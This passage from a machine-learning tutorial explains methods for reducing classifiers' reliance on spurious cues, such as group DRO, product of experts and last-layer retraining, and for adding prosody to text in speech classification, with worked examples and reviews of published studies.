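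Balancing the groups in the training data doesn't always improve worst-group accuracy. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, trained classifiers on 40% of the examples from each of ten data sets. For birds on land and water backgrounds, drawing the groups as equally as possible gave a worst-group accuracy of 83%, against 58% for a random draw. On the two text collections, balancing did slightly worse than a random draw (72% against 77% on CivilComments, and 58% against 61% on MNLI). In small balanced subsets of two image collections, taking the hardest examples from each group worked about as well as taking random ones, or worse.

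Mirroring balances the data by including each item in two versions. Niven and Kao's argument items show the typical failure, in which models trained on mirrored items learned combinations of words that still predicted the answer. "Please" is also hard to mirror. Most requests work with or without it, but "It's raining, please" is not normal English. Non-requests containing "please" would mostly be sentences about the word, such as "She always says please", and the classifier could learn "says please" as a new cue.

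Counterfactually edited training examples do something similar for existing data. Suppose we rewrite the 400 requests that contain "please" to leave out the word, and add the rewrites to the training data as requests. The absence of "please" then barely helps predict the label, since 500 of the 975 utterances without it are requests. But 94% of the utterances with the word are still requests, so the classifier can still label "He never says please" a request. Fixing this requires adding more non-requests that contain the word.

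Editing can also have side effects that a classifier learns to use as cues. For example, a classifier trained on one editor's rewrites may do well on that editor's test items simply because it has learned the editor's style. Ravuru and Srivastava kept their edited texts out of training partly for this reason and partly to save them for testing.

### Using labels for the cue

**Masking the cue** is the simplest repair. We delete "please" from the training data and from every input in use, and deploy the classifier retrained for the removal test. Its output can't depend on the word. In the worked example, performance drops by 9.5 points while the old correlation holds, and the new classifier may rely on the next easiest cue instead. Deleting the word from only a random half of the training utterances doesn't have the same effect, because 94% of the utterances that keep it are still requests.

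**Group distributionally robust optimisation** (group DRO) keeps the word and changes the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over the examples i in group g

Here θ stands for the network's weights, n_g for the size of group g, and ℓ for the loss on one example. A classifier that has learned exactly how predictive "please" is, and nothing else, has an average loss of 0.36, compared with 0.69 for a classifier that gives every utterance a probability of 50%. But its loss on the non-requests with "please" is 2.83, so under group DRO it is much worse than guessing and has to learn another cue.

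In practice the algorithm updates on all groups at once and gives more weight to those with high losses. Because small groups generalise worse, it may also add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant set by the user and n_g is the number of training examples in the group. The method needs a cue label for every training example. It also assumes that a low training loss on a group means the network has learned something general about it, but a network can also get a low loss by memorising the 25 exceptions. The usual protection is early stopping and a strong penalty on large network weights.

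**Last-layer retraining** freezes the network and fits a new final layer on a set with balanced groups. It works if the activations already contain the intended feature, which the frozen-activation check can establish beforehand. It is fast and needs cue labels only for the balanced set. The new layer has little to use if the feature is missing or the balanced set is tiny.

**Product of experts** trains the main classifier alongside a model that sees only the cue. During training, the two multiply their probabilities:

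p(y | x) ∝ p_cue(y | cue) × p_main(y | x)

We discard the cue-only model after training. Training the main classifier alongside it reverses the crowding-out that made "please" dominant. If the cue-only model already supplies the correct probabilities of 94.1% and 17.4%, the examples' pulls on the main classifier's weight for "please" cancel exactly at the start of training. The pull on a feature that marks every request correctly is still 212. The main classifier can therefore reduce its loss substantially by learning other features, but not by learning "please".

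The method assumes that the cue-only model captures the cue and little else. If that model is too powerful, it also learns the intended feature, and the main classifier then has little reason to learn it. The method also removes any legitimate evidence the cue carries, because the main classifier learns only what the cue can't explain. A weighted version also gives more weight to rare combinations of cue and label.

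**Erasing a direction** changes the activations. If v is the direction (a vector of length 1) in which activations with and without the cue differ, and z is the average activation without the cue, each activation a becomes

a′ = a − v(v · (a − z))

All examples now have the same value along v. This repair assumes that v carries no other useful information. If the intended feature lies at an angle of 30 degrees to v, erasing the cue leaves only half of that feature's strength. We should estimate v from examples with the same label, such as requests with and without "please". Otherwise, v will partly be the direction that separates requests from other utterances.

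### Limiting the influence of length in spoken-English tests

Some cues, such as length, are a matter of degree. Programs that mark spoken English give higher marks to longer answers, as examiners do, but a learner can exploit this by talking for longer. In an older attempt to fool an essay-marking program, the most successful entry repeated the same paragraphs 37 times. The program gave it the highest possible mark, while the human reader gave it the lowest.

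Gao, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, recount that case and propose a training criterion that limits such reliance:

L = −ρ(ŷ, y) + Σⱼ λⱼ ρ(ŷ, zⱼ)

Here ŷ denotes the program's marks, y the examiners' marks, and zⱼ a chosen property of the answers, such as the number of words. ρ is Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. Minimising L raises agreement with the examiners and lowers correlation with the property, and λⱼ sets the balance. Ranks change in jumps, so training uses a smooth approximation. The property need not be an input to the network, as long as a program can compute it for each answer.

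They tested the criterion on recordings from an online practice platform, with 300 submissions for the final evaluation. One marker read transcripts (ModernBERT) and the other heard the audio (wav2vec 2.0). These are the correlations without any penalty:

| | Examiners' marks | Word count | Speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners | – | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Text marker | 0.76 | 0.87 | – |
| Audio marker | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
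| Qwen2.5-72B, not trained on the task | 0.76 | 0.73 | – |

Raising λ steadily lowered the correlation with the penalised property. The text marker's correlation with word count fell to the examiners' level at a λ of about 0.13, and the audio marker's correlation with speaking time fell to their level at about 0.17. Gao and colleagues describe the text marker's agreement with examiners at that point as still competitive and the audio marker's loss of agreement as moderate, but they plot both without giving figures. Agreement fell more sharply at higher values of λ. The correlation with the speech recogniser's confidence, which they had not penalised, hardly changed until λ was high.

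A marker's marks can correlate with word count much more strongly than the examiners' do, even if it isn't using a shortcut. The examiners' marks contain variation that no program can predict, and this weakens their correlation with everything. Gao and colleagues nevertheless treat such a gap as the sign of a shortcut. Suppose a marker's errors are unrelated both to word count and to its own marks, so that it uses length exactly as much as is justified by the data. Its correlation with word count should then be roughly the examiners' correlation divided by its agreement with the examiners. For the text marker that is 0.66/0.76, or 0.87, which is what Gao and colleagues measured.

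Reducing the influence of length may still be wise, since learners can make their answers as long as they like. But the correlations don't show how much a learner would gain by rambling. Repeating part of an answer and checking whether the mark rises would test this directly, but the study reports no such test.

Aiming for the human level rather than zero makes sense for other cues too. In our table, the correlation between "please" and the correct label is 0.76. A perfect classifier's predictions would have the same correlation with "please", so a penalty that pushed it to zero would force mistakes.

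### Working without cue labels

Just Train Twice uses the first classifier's mistakes in place of group labels. We train a classifier, give more weight to the training examples it gets wrong, and train again from scratch. If the first classifier follows only the "please" rule, its 125 errors are exactly the examples in the two groups that break the rule.

Multiplying the weight of both groups by w divides the odds ratio for "please" by w². The unweighted odds ratio is 76, so a weight of about 8.7 makes the word uninformative. At a weight of 20, the odds ratio would be 0.19 and "please" would count as evidence against a request. Choosing w is difficult without cue labels, which are needed to compute worst-group accuracy.

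The method also assumes that the mistakes come from the cue. A first classifier that has memorised its training data makes hardly any mistakes. Ravuru and Srivastava left Just Train Twice out of their tests on toxic comments because BERT's error rate was only about 3%. Other mistakes come from wrong labels or very unusual examples, which should not be emphasised. When Dharmasiri and colleagues selected the 40% of examples that a first model found hardest, worst-group accuracy was 63% on CivilComments and 46% on MNLI, compared with 77% and 61% for random selection. Selecting examples is harsher than reweighting them, but it depends on the same assumption. In very small subsets, leaving out the hardest 3% of examples often helped.

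### How the repairs compare

Ravuru and Srivastava tried most of these repairs on two tasks. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" contains every word of "The judge thanked the lawyer" but does not entail it. Half of the pairs are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

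The second task was CivilComments, whose 16 groups are the toxic and non-toxic comments mentioning each of eight identities. The programs that had found the cues also supplied the group labels, so no one had to annotate anything. All figures are averages of three training runs.

| Repair | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | Toxic comments, worst group, BERT | Toxic comments, worst group, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
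| None | 52.4% | 74.5% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 78.0% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Weighted product of experts | 65.0% | 78.6% | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | no gain | no gain | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Retraining the whole network on balanced groups | 56.8% | 76.7% | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 58.2% | 72.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Erasing directions (LEACE) | 57.3% | 71.6% | 65.4% | 64.6% |

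The weighted product of experts raised BERT's HANS score by 12.6 points, but last-layer retraining was the best repair for toxic comments. It lowered BERT's overall accuracy there only from 92.6% to 91.0%. The result also matches the 70.1% that earlier researchers reported for last-layer retraining with hand-labelled groups.

Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the difference comes from how the shortcuts are structured. In toxic comments, the cues are mostly identity words associated with one label, and the frozen network already separates toxic from non-toxic comments well, so reweighting its features is enough. In MNLI, the cues are patterns spread over three labels, and a new final layer is too simple to separate them. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because retraining all of BERT on the balanced groups gained only 4.4 points on HANS. Running the frozen-activation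 check on both tasks would test the idea more directly.

The best repair of BERT raised its average accuracy on the three types of HANS pair without entailment from about 5% to 37%, so the model still wrongly answered "entailment" for most of these pairs. Results for the type with reordered words varied a lot between training runs. RoBERTa without repair did better on HANS than every repaired BERT. Changing the pretrained model is therefore worth trying, although the unrepaired RoBERTa did worse than BERT on toxic comments.

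Erasing directions lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points, probably because those directions contained information that the model needed for the task.

They also repeated the removal test on repaired BERT models. Last-layer retraining reduced the mean shift by 62% and product of experts reduced it by 52%, with large differences between runs. A repair should reduce the shift, but a smaller shift doesn't guarantee better answers, because a classifier could stop using "please" without using anything else in its place.

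### When suppressing a cue hides abuse

Identity words, such as those for a religion or sexuality, can help a classifier detect toxicity, since people do direct abuse at the groups they name. Ravuru and Srivastava compared product of experts using their own cues, most of them identity-related, with versions that used three simpler lists, one consisting entirely of insults. With their own cues, the classifier wrongly flagged fewer non-toxic comments about all eight identities, which raised its accuracy on those comments by 0.1 to 6.1 points. But it also missed more toxic comments about all eight, which lowered its accuracy on them by 0.9 to 5.9 points.

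The average over the 16 groups was nearly the same for all versions, so it would have hidden the trade-off. The comparison is with other repairs, so it doesn't show that this repair missed more abuse than no repair. Accuracy on toxic comments mentioning Christians, the group where the unrepaired BERT did worst, rose from about 59% to 67%. A moderation team would need both error rates for each identity, before and after the repair, and would have to decide which mistakes matter more.

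### When examples that break the pattern are scarce

All of these comparisons used thousands of examples. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five repairs on image classifiers with far less data. Eight of their nine data sets had 800 training images, with only eight in each group that broke the pattern, and another two per group for choosing settings. The ninth, made up of microscope images of ovarian follicles, had at least 93 training images per group.

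They ran the repairs that need cue labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels inferred by clustering attribution maps. The clustering method, which comes from the study that found the source tags on horse pictures, produced no usable labels for four of the nine data sets. In the worst case, only 20% of the labels it gave to a minority group were right. The table shows the mean gain over the other five data sets in average group accuracy, which counts every group equally.

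| Repair | Gain with true cue labels | Gain with inferred labels |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | 5.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Group DRO | 7.3 points | 6.5 points |
| Erasing a direction | 13.9 points | 10.7 points |
| Penalising sensitivity to that direction | 15.4 points | 12.1 points |
| Counterfactual training examples | 21.3 points | 21.3 points (uses no cue labels) |

Erasing a direction improved the classifier every time, even with poor labels. The penalty worked better on average but less consistently, and with inferred labels it made the follicle classifier worse.

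The counterfactual method had the largest gains. A program alters an image until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. The comparison favours this method, because the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which the other repairs never had. Delzer and Bender intend the teacher to stand in for a human expert. Bender also helped to develop the method. For text, the equivalent would be to delete "please" from "Please close the door", find that the classifier no longer labels the sentence a request, and have a person confirm that it still is one.

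Last-layer retraining gave a weak result because the balanced set came from the original training images. In most cases the network already classified all 32 images in the set correctly, so there was almost no error left to learn from. On the follicles, where the network classified only 82% of the balanced set correctly before retraining, average group accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.7%. The balanced examples should therefore be ones the network has not trained on. Delzer and Bender reused training images only to give every method the same data.

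Settings were hard to choose for every method that relied on group accuracy. With two validation images in a group, one lucky answer changes that group's score by 50 points. On the follicles, the version of direction erasure that did best in validation scored 76.6% on the test, while an otherwise identical version with a different estimate of the direction scored 81.1%. These networks were trained from scratch on images, so a pretrained text model may respond better to the same repairs. Even so, if the training data contains only a handful of exceptions, collecting more is probably a better use of time than trying another algorithm.

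### Choosing a repair

The removal test and its retrained version narrow the choice considerably:

1. **Removing the cue changes little more than removing a control word.** Leave this cue alone. When Ravuru and Srivastava repaired BERT for sentiment words that had failed the removal test, accuracy on other review collections mostly stayed flat or fell, though they tried this with only one training run. If the classifier still fails where the cue and the label disagree, look for a second cue that occurs alongside the first.
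2. **Removing the cue changes a lot.** Decide whether the correlation will hold in use. If it will, and nobody can exploit it, the classifier may be right to use the cue. If the cue is legitimate but too influential, limit its influence instead of removing it.
3. **A classifier retrained without the cue does badly too.** Reweighting the same examples is unlikely to help. Try a stronger pretrained model or get other information about the utterance.
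4. **The retrained classifier does well.** If the word is dispensable, this classifier may already be the repair. Otherwise, run the frozen-activation check. If the activations contain the intended feature, retrain the last layer on balanced examples that the network has not seen.
5. **The activations lack the feature.** Retrain the whole network, with new or edited examples if possible, and otherwise with product of experts or group DRO. If no program or person can label the cue, try Just Train Twice, but first read a sample of the mistakes it would emphasise.

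After any repair, we should repeat the removal test and measure performance on every group over several training runs, using data not used in the repair. For the request classifier, we should therefore collect far more than 25 non-requests with "please" before starting, and set some of them aside for the final test.

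## Adding prosody as a second signal

Deleting "please" from a transcript doesn't change the speaker's voice. Someone who wants the door closed usually still sounds that way, so a classifier with access to the recording may succeed where one that has only the text fails. Prosody can stand in for the missing word under three conditions:

- It carries information about the label.
- Its errors are unrelated to the word. If people only sound as if they are asking when they also say "please", the voice is no help with the other requests.
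- It has enough weight in the decision when the word is absent.

The last condition is easy to overlook. A classifier can include prosody, weigh it correctly, and still never change a decision because of it.

### How good the prosody has to be

Suppose a program analyses only the voice and outputs "sounds like a request" or "doesn't". It is right a share q of the time, for requests and other utterances alike. Suppose also that the word and the sound are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether an utterance is a request, the presence of "please" tells us nothing more about how it sounds. The evidence then adds up:

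log odds of a request = log prior odds + log [P(word | request) / P(word | other)] + log [P(sound | request) / P(sound | other)]

Here "word" means whether "please" is present. Requests and other utterances are equally common in our table, so the prior odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. The other terms come from these ratios:

- If "please" is present, it counts 0.80/0.05, or 16 to 1, for a request.
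- If "please" is absent, its absence counts 0.95/0.20, or 4.75 to 1, against a request.
- If the utterance sounds like a request, that counts q/(1 − q) to 1 for a request.

Without "please", prosody can therefore change the decision only if q/(1 − q) is greater than 4.75, so q must be above 4.75/5.75, or 82.6%. In other words, prosody has to be more accurate than always answering "not a request", which is right for 475 of the 575 utterances without "please". To overrule a "please", prosody would have to be right more than 94.1% of the time.

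| Accuracy of the prosody alone | Probability of a request if it sounds like one but lacks "please" | Accuracy on ordinary utterances | Accuracy with every "please" deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prosody | 17% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 75% | 39% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 85% | 54% | 88.9% | 85% |

At 75% accuracy, prosody more than doubles the probability of a request, but the probability stays below one half and no decision changes. At 85%, prosody determines the classification of all 575 utterances without the word, and about 489 of them are classified correctly. Together with the 400 requests that contain "please", that makes 889 correct out of 1,000. Accuracy on the ordinary test rises by only 1.4 points, while accuracy without the word rises by 35 points, so someone who looked only at the ordinary test might conclude that the audio wasn't worth recording.

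The threshold of 82.6% reflects how often "please" occurs in the training data. In the everyday conversations that Chalfoun and colleagues studied, only 7% of requests contained the word. At that rate, its absence would count against a request by at most 1/0.93, or 1.08 to 1, and a prosodic signal that was right more than 52% of the time could change the decision. A signal that was right 75% of the time would be very useful in such conversations, but it would never change the decision of a classifier trained on our table.

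Real prosody also varies in clarity. Suppose the program is right 90% of the time on the half of utterances with clear intonation and 60% of the time on the half with vague intonation. The average is still 75%, but clear intonation now gives odds of 9 to 1, which is enough to outweigh a missing "please". Accuracy with the word deleted is then 70% instead of 50%, and ordinary accuracy rises to 89.6%. The prosody program should therefore pass on a probability for each utterance, because a yes or no doesn't show which cases are clear.

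The independence assumption can fail. Suppose the volunteers used a special polite voice exactly when they said "please". That voice would predict the label with 87.5% accuracy, well above the threshold, but would still miss all 100 requests without the word. Deleting "please" only from the transcript would not reveal the problem, just as it did not reveal the microphone click. We should therefore measure prosody's accuracy separately on utterances in which the speaker did not say "please".

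### How much the voice adds to the text

Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, measured how much information text and audio carry about three properties of a spoken sentence. They measured it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The information in the text is the amount by which seeing the text reduces uncertainty about a property's label. They estimated the remaining uncertainty by training classifiers and taking the average loss on test data. The text classifiers were versions of GPT-2, and the main audio classifiers used Whisper, a speech recognition model.

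The sarcasm data were 690 lines from television comedies. The other two sets came from podcasts. One was labelled with ten emotions, and the other was divided into questions and non-questions, with the punctuation removed.

| Property | Total uncertainty | Information in text | Information in audio | Extra in audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.98 bits | 0.016 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 2.58 bits | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
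| Question or not | 0.99 bits | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.38 |

The audio contained roughly 14 times as much information about sarcasm as the text did and 9 times as much about emotion, but only 2.4 times as much about questions. Yadavalli and colleagues conclude that prosody adds comparatively little for questions, because word order already marks many of them. That is true relative to the text, but the audio adds nearly twice as many bits for questions as for sarcasm and removes a larger share of the total uncertainty (38% against 20%).

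We can roughly convert these amounts into accuracies for the request example. For two equally common labels, a yes/no signal that is right 76% of the time carries about 0.20 bits, and one that is right 85% of the time carries about 0.39 bits. An extra signal as informative as prosody is for sarcasm would therefore fall below the 82.6% threshold, while one as informative as prosody is for questions would just pass it. Prosody may carry a different amount of information about requests.

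The estimate of extra information also covers the whole recording, not only its prosody. Yadavalli and colleagues assume that everything other than text and prosody, such as background noise and the speaker's identity, is mostly irrelevant to the label. But in a comedy, some characters may be sarcastic more often than others, and a classifier could learn their voices. Yadavalli and colleagues mention that laughter may also contribute. They concede that a stronger text model might extract more information from the words, which would shrink the difference, and that including the preceding conversation would probably make the text more informative too.

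### Words and prosody in telephone calls

Adding the evidence from words and prosody is an old method. Shriberg, Bates and colleagues (1998), in *Can Prosody Aid the Automatic Classification of Dialog Acts in Conversational Speech?*, used it to classify dialogue acts (what an utterance does in a conversation, such as asking, stating or agreeing) in more than 1,000 telephone conversations between strangers. They trained a language model on the words for each type of act, and separately trained decision trees on prosody, using duration, pauses, pitch, loudness and speaking rate. They then multiplied the two results, which is the same as adding their logarithms.

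They knew that the independence assumption was a simplification. People talking about their favourite sports team use different words than when they talk about their finances, and they also sound livelier. Utterance length also violates the assumption, because it appears both as a duration in the prosody and as a number of words in the text. To balance the two parts, they gave one an adjustable weight. They chose this weight on the test data, but they report that a range of weights gave similar results.

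All the tasks used equal numbers of each type of act. These are the results on the larger test set, with correct transcripts:

| Task | Chance | Prosody | Words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven types of act | 14.3% | 41.2% | 67.6% | 70.0% |
| Question or statement | 50% | 74.2% | 83.7% | 85.6% |
| Unfinished utterance or not | 50% | 72.2% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Agreement or mere acknowledgement | 50% | 68.8% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

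Prosody helped most with the last task, where words such as "right" and "yeah" can serve either purpose. The gain for unfinished utterances was not significant.

On a smaller set, Shriberg and colleagues also used the output of a speech recogniser that got 41% of the words wrong. For questions, adding prosody raised accuracy from 75.4% to 79.8% with the recognised words, and from 85.9% to 87.6% with the correct words. They describe the gain as consistently larger with recognised words, but for agreements it was slightly smaller (3.5 points against 3.8). With 214 to 366 utterances per two-way task, none of these differences is conclusive.

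The labels that Shriberg and colleagues used may understate the value of prosody. The labellers read transcripts without listening to the calls, so an utterance whose meaning depended on its tone could get the label that its words suggested. Shriberg and colleagues also discarded the utterances that the labellers had flagged as ambiguous, which are the ones where tone matters most. When one labeller later listened to 44 conversations, she changed under 2% of the labels, most often from acknowledgement to agreement. When she paid particular attention to that distinction in other calls, she changed about 10% of the acknowledgements.

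They also tested which prosodic features mattered by leaving out one type at a time and training a new tree. A tree without any pitch features distinguished questions from statements as well as the full tree did, even though pitch is the textbook sign of a question. It used duration, pauses and speaking rate instead, including features that the full tree had never used. Removing any other single type made no significant difference either.

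This redundancy depended on how they defined the task. Questions such as "Do you have to have any special training?" tend to end with rising pitch, while "How old are you?" often ends with a fall, as statements do. When they used the tree to separate three kinds of question from each other and from statements, it scored 47%, where chance was 25%, and leaving out pitch now lowered the score sharply. Putting all questions in one class had averaged the rises with the falls. A request classifier could have the same problem, since a polite question and a curt order are both requests but sound very different.

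In all of these tests, the tree was retrained after features were removed, so the results show that other prosodic features contain much of the same information as pitch. A tree that had already learned to use pitch might still have failed if pitch were removed at test time.

### Taking the words out of a turn-taking model

*The Role of Prosodic and Lexical Cues in Turn-Taking* (O'Connor Russell, Charuau and Harte, 2026) tested both kinds of removal. In conversation, people use words and prosody to predict when the other speaker is about to finish. A spoken assistant that waits for silence responds too late. The researchers studied a model that predicts who will be speaking over the next two seconds. Its pretrained speech encoder, which converts sound into activations, stays frozen while further layers learn the task.

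They used 1,657 conversations in American English, about 850 hours. A vocoder, a program that takes speech apart and reassembles it, let them alter one aspect at a time:

- **To remove the words**, they replaced the part of the sound that distinguishes vowels and consonants with noise, but kept the pitch and loudness of the original. A speech recogniser got practically every word wrong.
- **To remove much of the prosody**, they kept the words intelligible and set pitch and loudness to a constant level. The timing stayed as it was.

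In one task, the model had to distinguish speech just before a change of speaker from speech in the middle of a turn. In the other, it had to distinguish speech before a change of speaker from speech before a pause after which the same person continued. The scores are balanced accuracies, so guessing gives 50%.

| | Change of speaker or middle of turn | Change of speaker or pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on clean speech | 85% | 80% |
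| Words removed at test only | 60% | 61% |
| Words removed in training and test | 78% | 69% |
| Pitch and loudness flattened at test only | 68% | 63% |
| Pitch and loudness flattened in training and test | 74% | 70% |

Without retraining, the model that O'Connor Russell and colleagues tested was better than chance on prosody alone, but its accuracy on the first task fell by 25 points. Retraining recovered 18 of those points, so, splitting the drop as before, only 7 came from information lost with the words. On the second task, retraining recovered 8 of 19 points. These results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that when one kind of cue is disrupted, such models "reliably use the other without additional training".

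They also say the retrained model kept 91% of the clean-speech accuracy, which is 78 divided by 85. By that measure, guessing would keep 59%. If we count only accuracy above chance, the retrained model kept 80% and the original model kept 29%.

Flattening pitch and loudness while leaving the words intact lowered the original model's score on the first task by 17 points, so the model relied on prosody in ordinary speech. Yet it scored only 60% on prosody alone. It should have scored much higher if it had added independent contributions from words and prosody, and the missing words had contributed nothing. One possible explanation is that the noise, which was unlike anything in the model's training data, pushed its output in one direction, as blanks can do in text. Another is that the model used prosody mainly in combination with particular words.

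The decision threshold may also have contributed to the lower accuracy, since the researchers tuned it on validation data. If those data were clean speech, a general shift in the model's output on the altered speech could have lowered accuracy even where the model still ranked the examples well. The researchers could check this easily by retuning the threshold on the altered speech, without retraining the model.

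A further experiment gives better support for their claim. They mixed the original speech with prosody-matched noise at ten times the power of the speech, so that the recogniser could not make out the words. The model trained on clean speech scored 66% on the second task, compared with 52% under ordinary background noise that hid the words about as well. The model must therefore have used prosody to some extent without retraining, although the mixture still contained the original speech.

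They also repeated the test with another encoder, wav2vec 2.0. Accuracy was 93% on clean speech and 92% with either the words or the prosody removed. That encoder also processes the sound that follows the moment of prediction, which, as the researchers point out, makes its performance unrealistic. The model may not need either cue if its input already contains traces of what happens next, so its steady accuracy may not reflect an ability to switch between cues.

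Prosody and words are each useful for turn-taking, and the frozen encoder passes on enough prosody for retrained layers to use. The results do not show that the two are conditionally independent. To test that, we would have to check whether the model trained without words and the model trained on flattened speech fail on the same examples.

In *The Role of Prosody in Spoken Question Answering*, Chi, de Seyssel and Schluter (2025) found a similar gap on a harder task, locating the answer to a spoken question in a spoken passage. They removed most of the words by filtering out all sound above 300 hertz. On a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with the right answer, a model trained on natural speech scored 33.3 on natural speech but only 10.0 on filtered speech. A model trained on filtered speech scored 18.5 on filtered speech, and white noise gave 6.0.

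Some of that 18.5 may come from words that survived the filter. A speech recogniser trained on filtered speech still got more than 40% of the words right. When Chi and colleagues paired the questions with random passages, the score of the model trained on filtered speech fell from 18.3 to 9.8, so the model had been using some connection between question and passage. Emphasis can mark an important phrase, but it seems unlikely that emphasis alone could connect that phrase to a particular question.

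### Hiding the word during training

O'Connor Russell and colleagues also trained the turn-taking model on a mix of three quarters clean conversations and one quarter conversations with prosody-matched noise. This raised its accuracy on the altered speech. Adding ordinary background noise to a quarter of the conversations did not help where the noise hid the words, so exposure to noise alone does not explain the improvement.

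The request example shows why a mixture can work. If we delete "please" from a random share h of the training utterances, the absence of the word counts

(0.95 + 0.05h) / (0.20 + 0.80h) to 1

against a request. Its presence still counts 16 to 1 in favour. If the prosody is right 75% of the time, the results are:

| Share of training utterances with the word hidden | Absence counts against a request | Accuracy the prosody must exceed | Accuracy on ordinary utterances | Accuracy with every "please" deleted |
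|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 to 1 | 82.6% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 3.41 to 1 | 77.3% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 25% | 2.41 to 1 | 70.6% | 83.1% | 75% |
| 50% | 1.63 to 1 | 61.9% | 83.1% | 75% |

Hiding the word in a quarter of the utterances lowers the threshold to 70.6%. Prosody is right 75% of the time, so the classifier now uses it whenever the word is absent. Accuracy without the word rises by 25 points. Ordinary accuracy falls by 4.4 points because, on the 575 utterances that never had the word, the classifier now uses prosody instead of a rule that is right 82.6% of the time.

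That exchange is worthwhile if, in use, the word will be missing from more than about 15% of the utterances that would otherwise resemble the training data. We would have to hide the word in the same share of training utterances before the 75% signal had any effect. The best hiding rate is therefore our best estimate of how often the word will be missing in use.

The system can avoid the loss if it can tell that a word is missing. For example, the speech recogniser could report when it cannot make out part of an utterance, and the classifier could receive this report as a separate marker. The classifier can then learn that a marked input gives no evidence about whether "please" was said, and follow any prosody signal that is right more than half the time. On unmarked inputs, the absence of the word still counts 4.75 to 1. The 75% signal then gives 75% accuracy on marked inputs, and accuracy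 on unmarked inputs stays at 87.5%.

*ROAM-ASD* (2026) describes a system that makes this distinction when identifying which person in a video is speaking. During training, the researchers remove the audio input with a probability of 0.15, and with a probability of 0.10 they keep the input but set the sound to zero. The system can thus learn to tell a missing microphone from a silent room. A marker would not help with people who never say "please", since nothing is missing from the recording of "Close the door".

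Modality dropout, which removes whole types of input at random during training, also helps keep a model from settling on the easiest cue. *When More Modalities Hurt* (2026) reports that an engine-fault classifier using text, sensor data and fault codes did not consistently outperform one using text alone. The paper's explanation is that the network relied on its strongest input and treated the rest as noise. The remedy was to drop each input with a probability of 0.2 during training, always keeping at least one.

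### Detecting speech addressed to a device

*Modality Dropout for Multimodal Device Directed Speech Detection* (Krishna, Dharur and colleagues, 2023) tested modality dropout with prosody as one of the inputs. A voice assistant has to tell commands from conversation between people in the same room. People tend to speak more loudly, slowly and clearly to a machine, with fewer "uhs" and "ums", so prosody should help. The researchers recorded 1,300 people solving puzzles together and asking an assistant for answers.

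They combined four classifiers, one each for the text, the general sound, the speech recogniser's alternative guesses, and the prosody. Their main measure is the share of non-command speech that the system accepts when it is set to reject 10% of real commands. The prosody classifier was the weakest of the four, with 33.6% false acceptances, compared with 20.5% for the best. The table shows the combined systems. For the last column, the researchers removed 30% of each classifier's outputs at random.

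| System | All inputs present | 30% missing |
|---|---|---|
| Three classifiers without prosody | 7.1% | 21.9% |
| Prosody added | 6.5% | 11.5% |
| Prosody added, with modality dropout in training | 5.7% | 10.6% |

Prosody made little difference when inputs were complete, but it nearly halved the false acceptances when inputs were missing. The 85% signal in our example likewise mattered mainly when the word was gone. Adding modality dropout reduced those false acceptances by less than one further point.

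Some of the benefit of prosody may come simply from having a fourth input. If each output is missing 30% of the time, all three are missing in 2.7% of cases and all four in 0.8%. Adding another word-based classifier would show how much of the gain is specific to prosody. Krishna and colleagues also filled the gaps with extreme values, such as −99999, which were probably new to a network trained on complete inputs. The filler may therefore account for part of the 21.9%, and a neutral value might have given a lower figure.

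### Early and late fusion

The same study compared ways of combining the inputs. In late fusion, each input has its own classifier and the system combines only their final scores, as in our sum of log ratios. In early fusion, a single network receives all the inputs. Intermediate fusion trains a new network on the activations just before each classifier's output. With the three classifiers that did not use prosody, averaging the scores gave 14.5% false acceptances, a small network trained on the scores gave 13.8%, and intermediate fusion gave 7.1%.

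Late fusion combines a single score from each classifier, so it discards most of what each has extracted. It also cannot represent interactions between tone and wording, such as when the same tone indicates a request with one wording and sarcasm with another. If the signals overlap, adding their log ratios counts the shared evidence twice.

Late fusion also has advantages. Because the prosody classifier trains alone, "please" cannot keep it from learning prosody, as it can in a network that receives both signals from the start. We can also see how much each signal contributed, and leave out the term for a signal we know is missing. Intermediate fusion with separately trained parts, which Krishna and colleagues used, keeps the first advantage, but the network that combines the parts can still rely mostly on one of them.

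In *A Multimodal Approach to Device-Directed Speech Detection with Large Language Models*, Wagner, Churchill and colleagues (2024) combined the inputs earlier. They converted the audio into a vector, placed it before the words in GPT-2's input, and trained the model to answer whether someone was addressing the device. With Whisper as the audio encoder, the error rate was 12.7% for text alone, 11.0% for audio alone and 8.6% for both, measured at the setting where the system misses commands and accepts other speech at equal rates.

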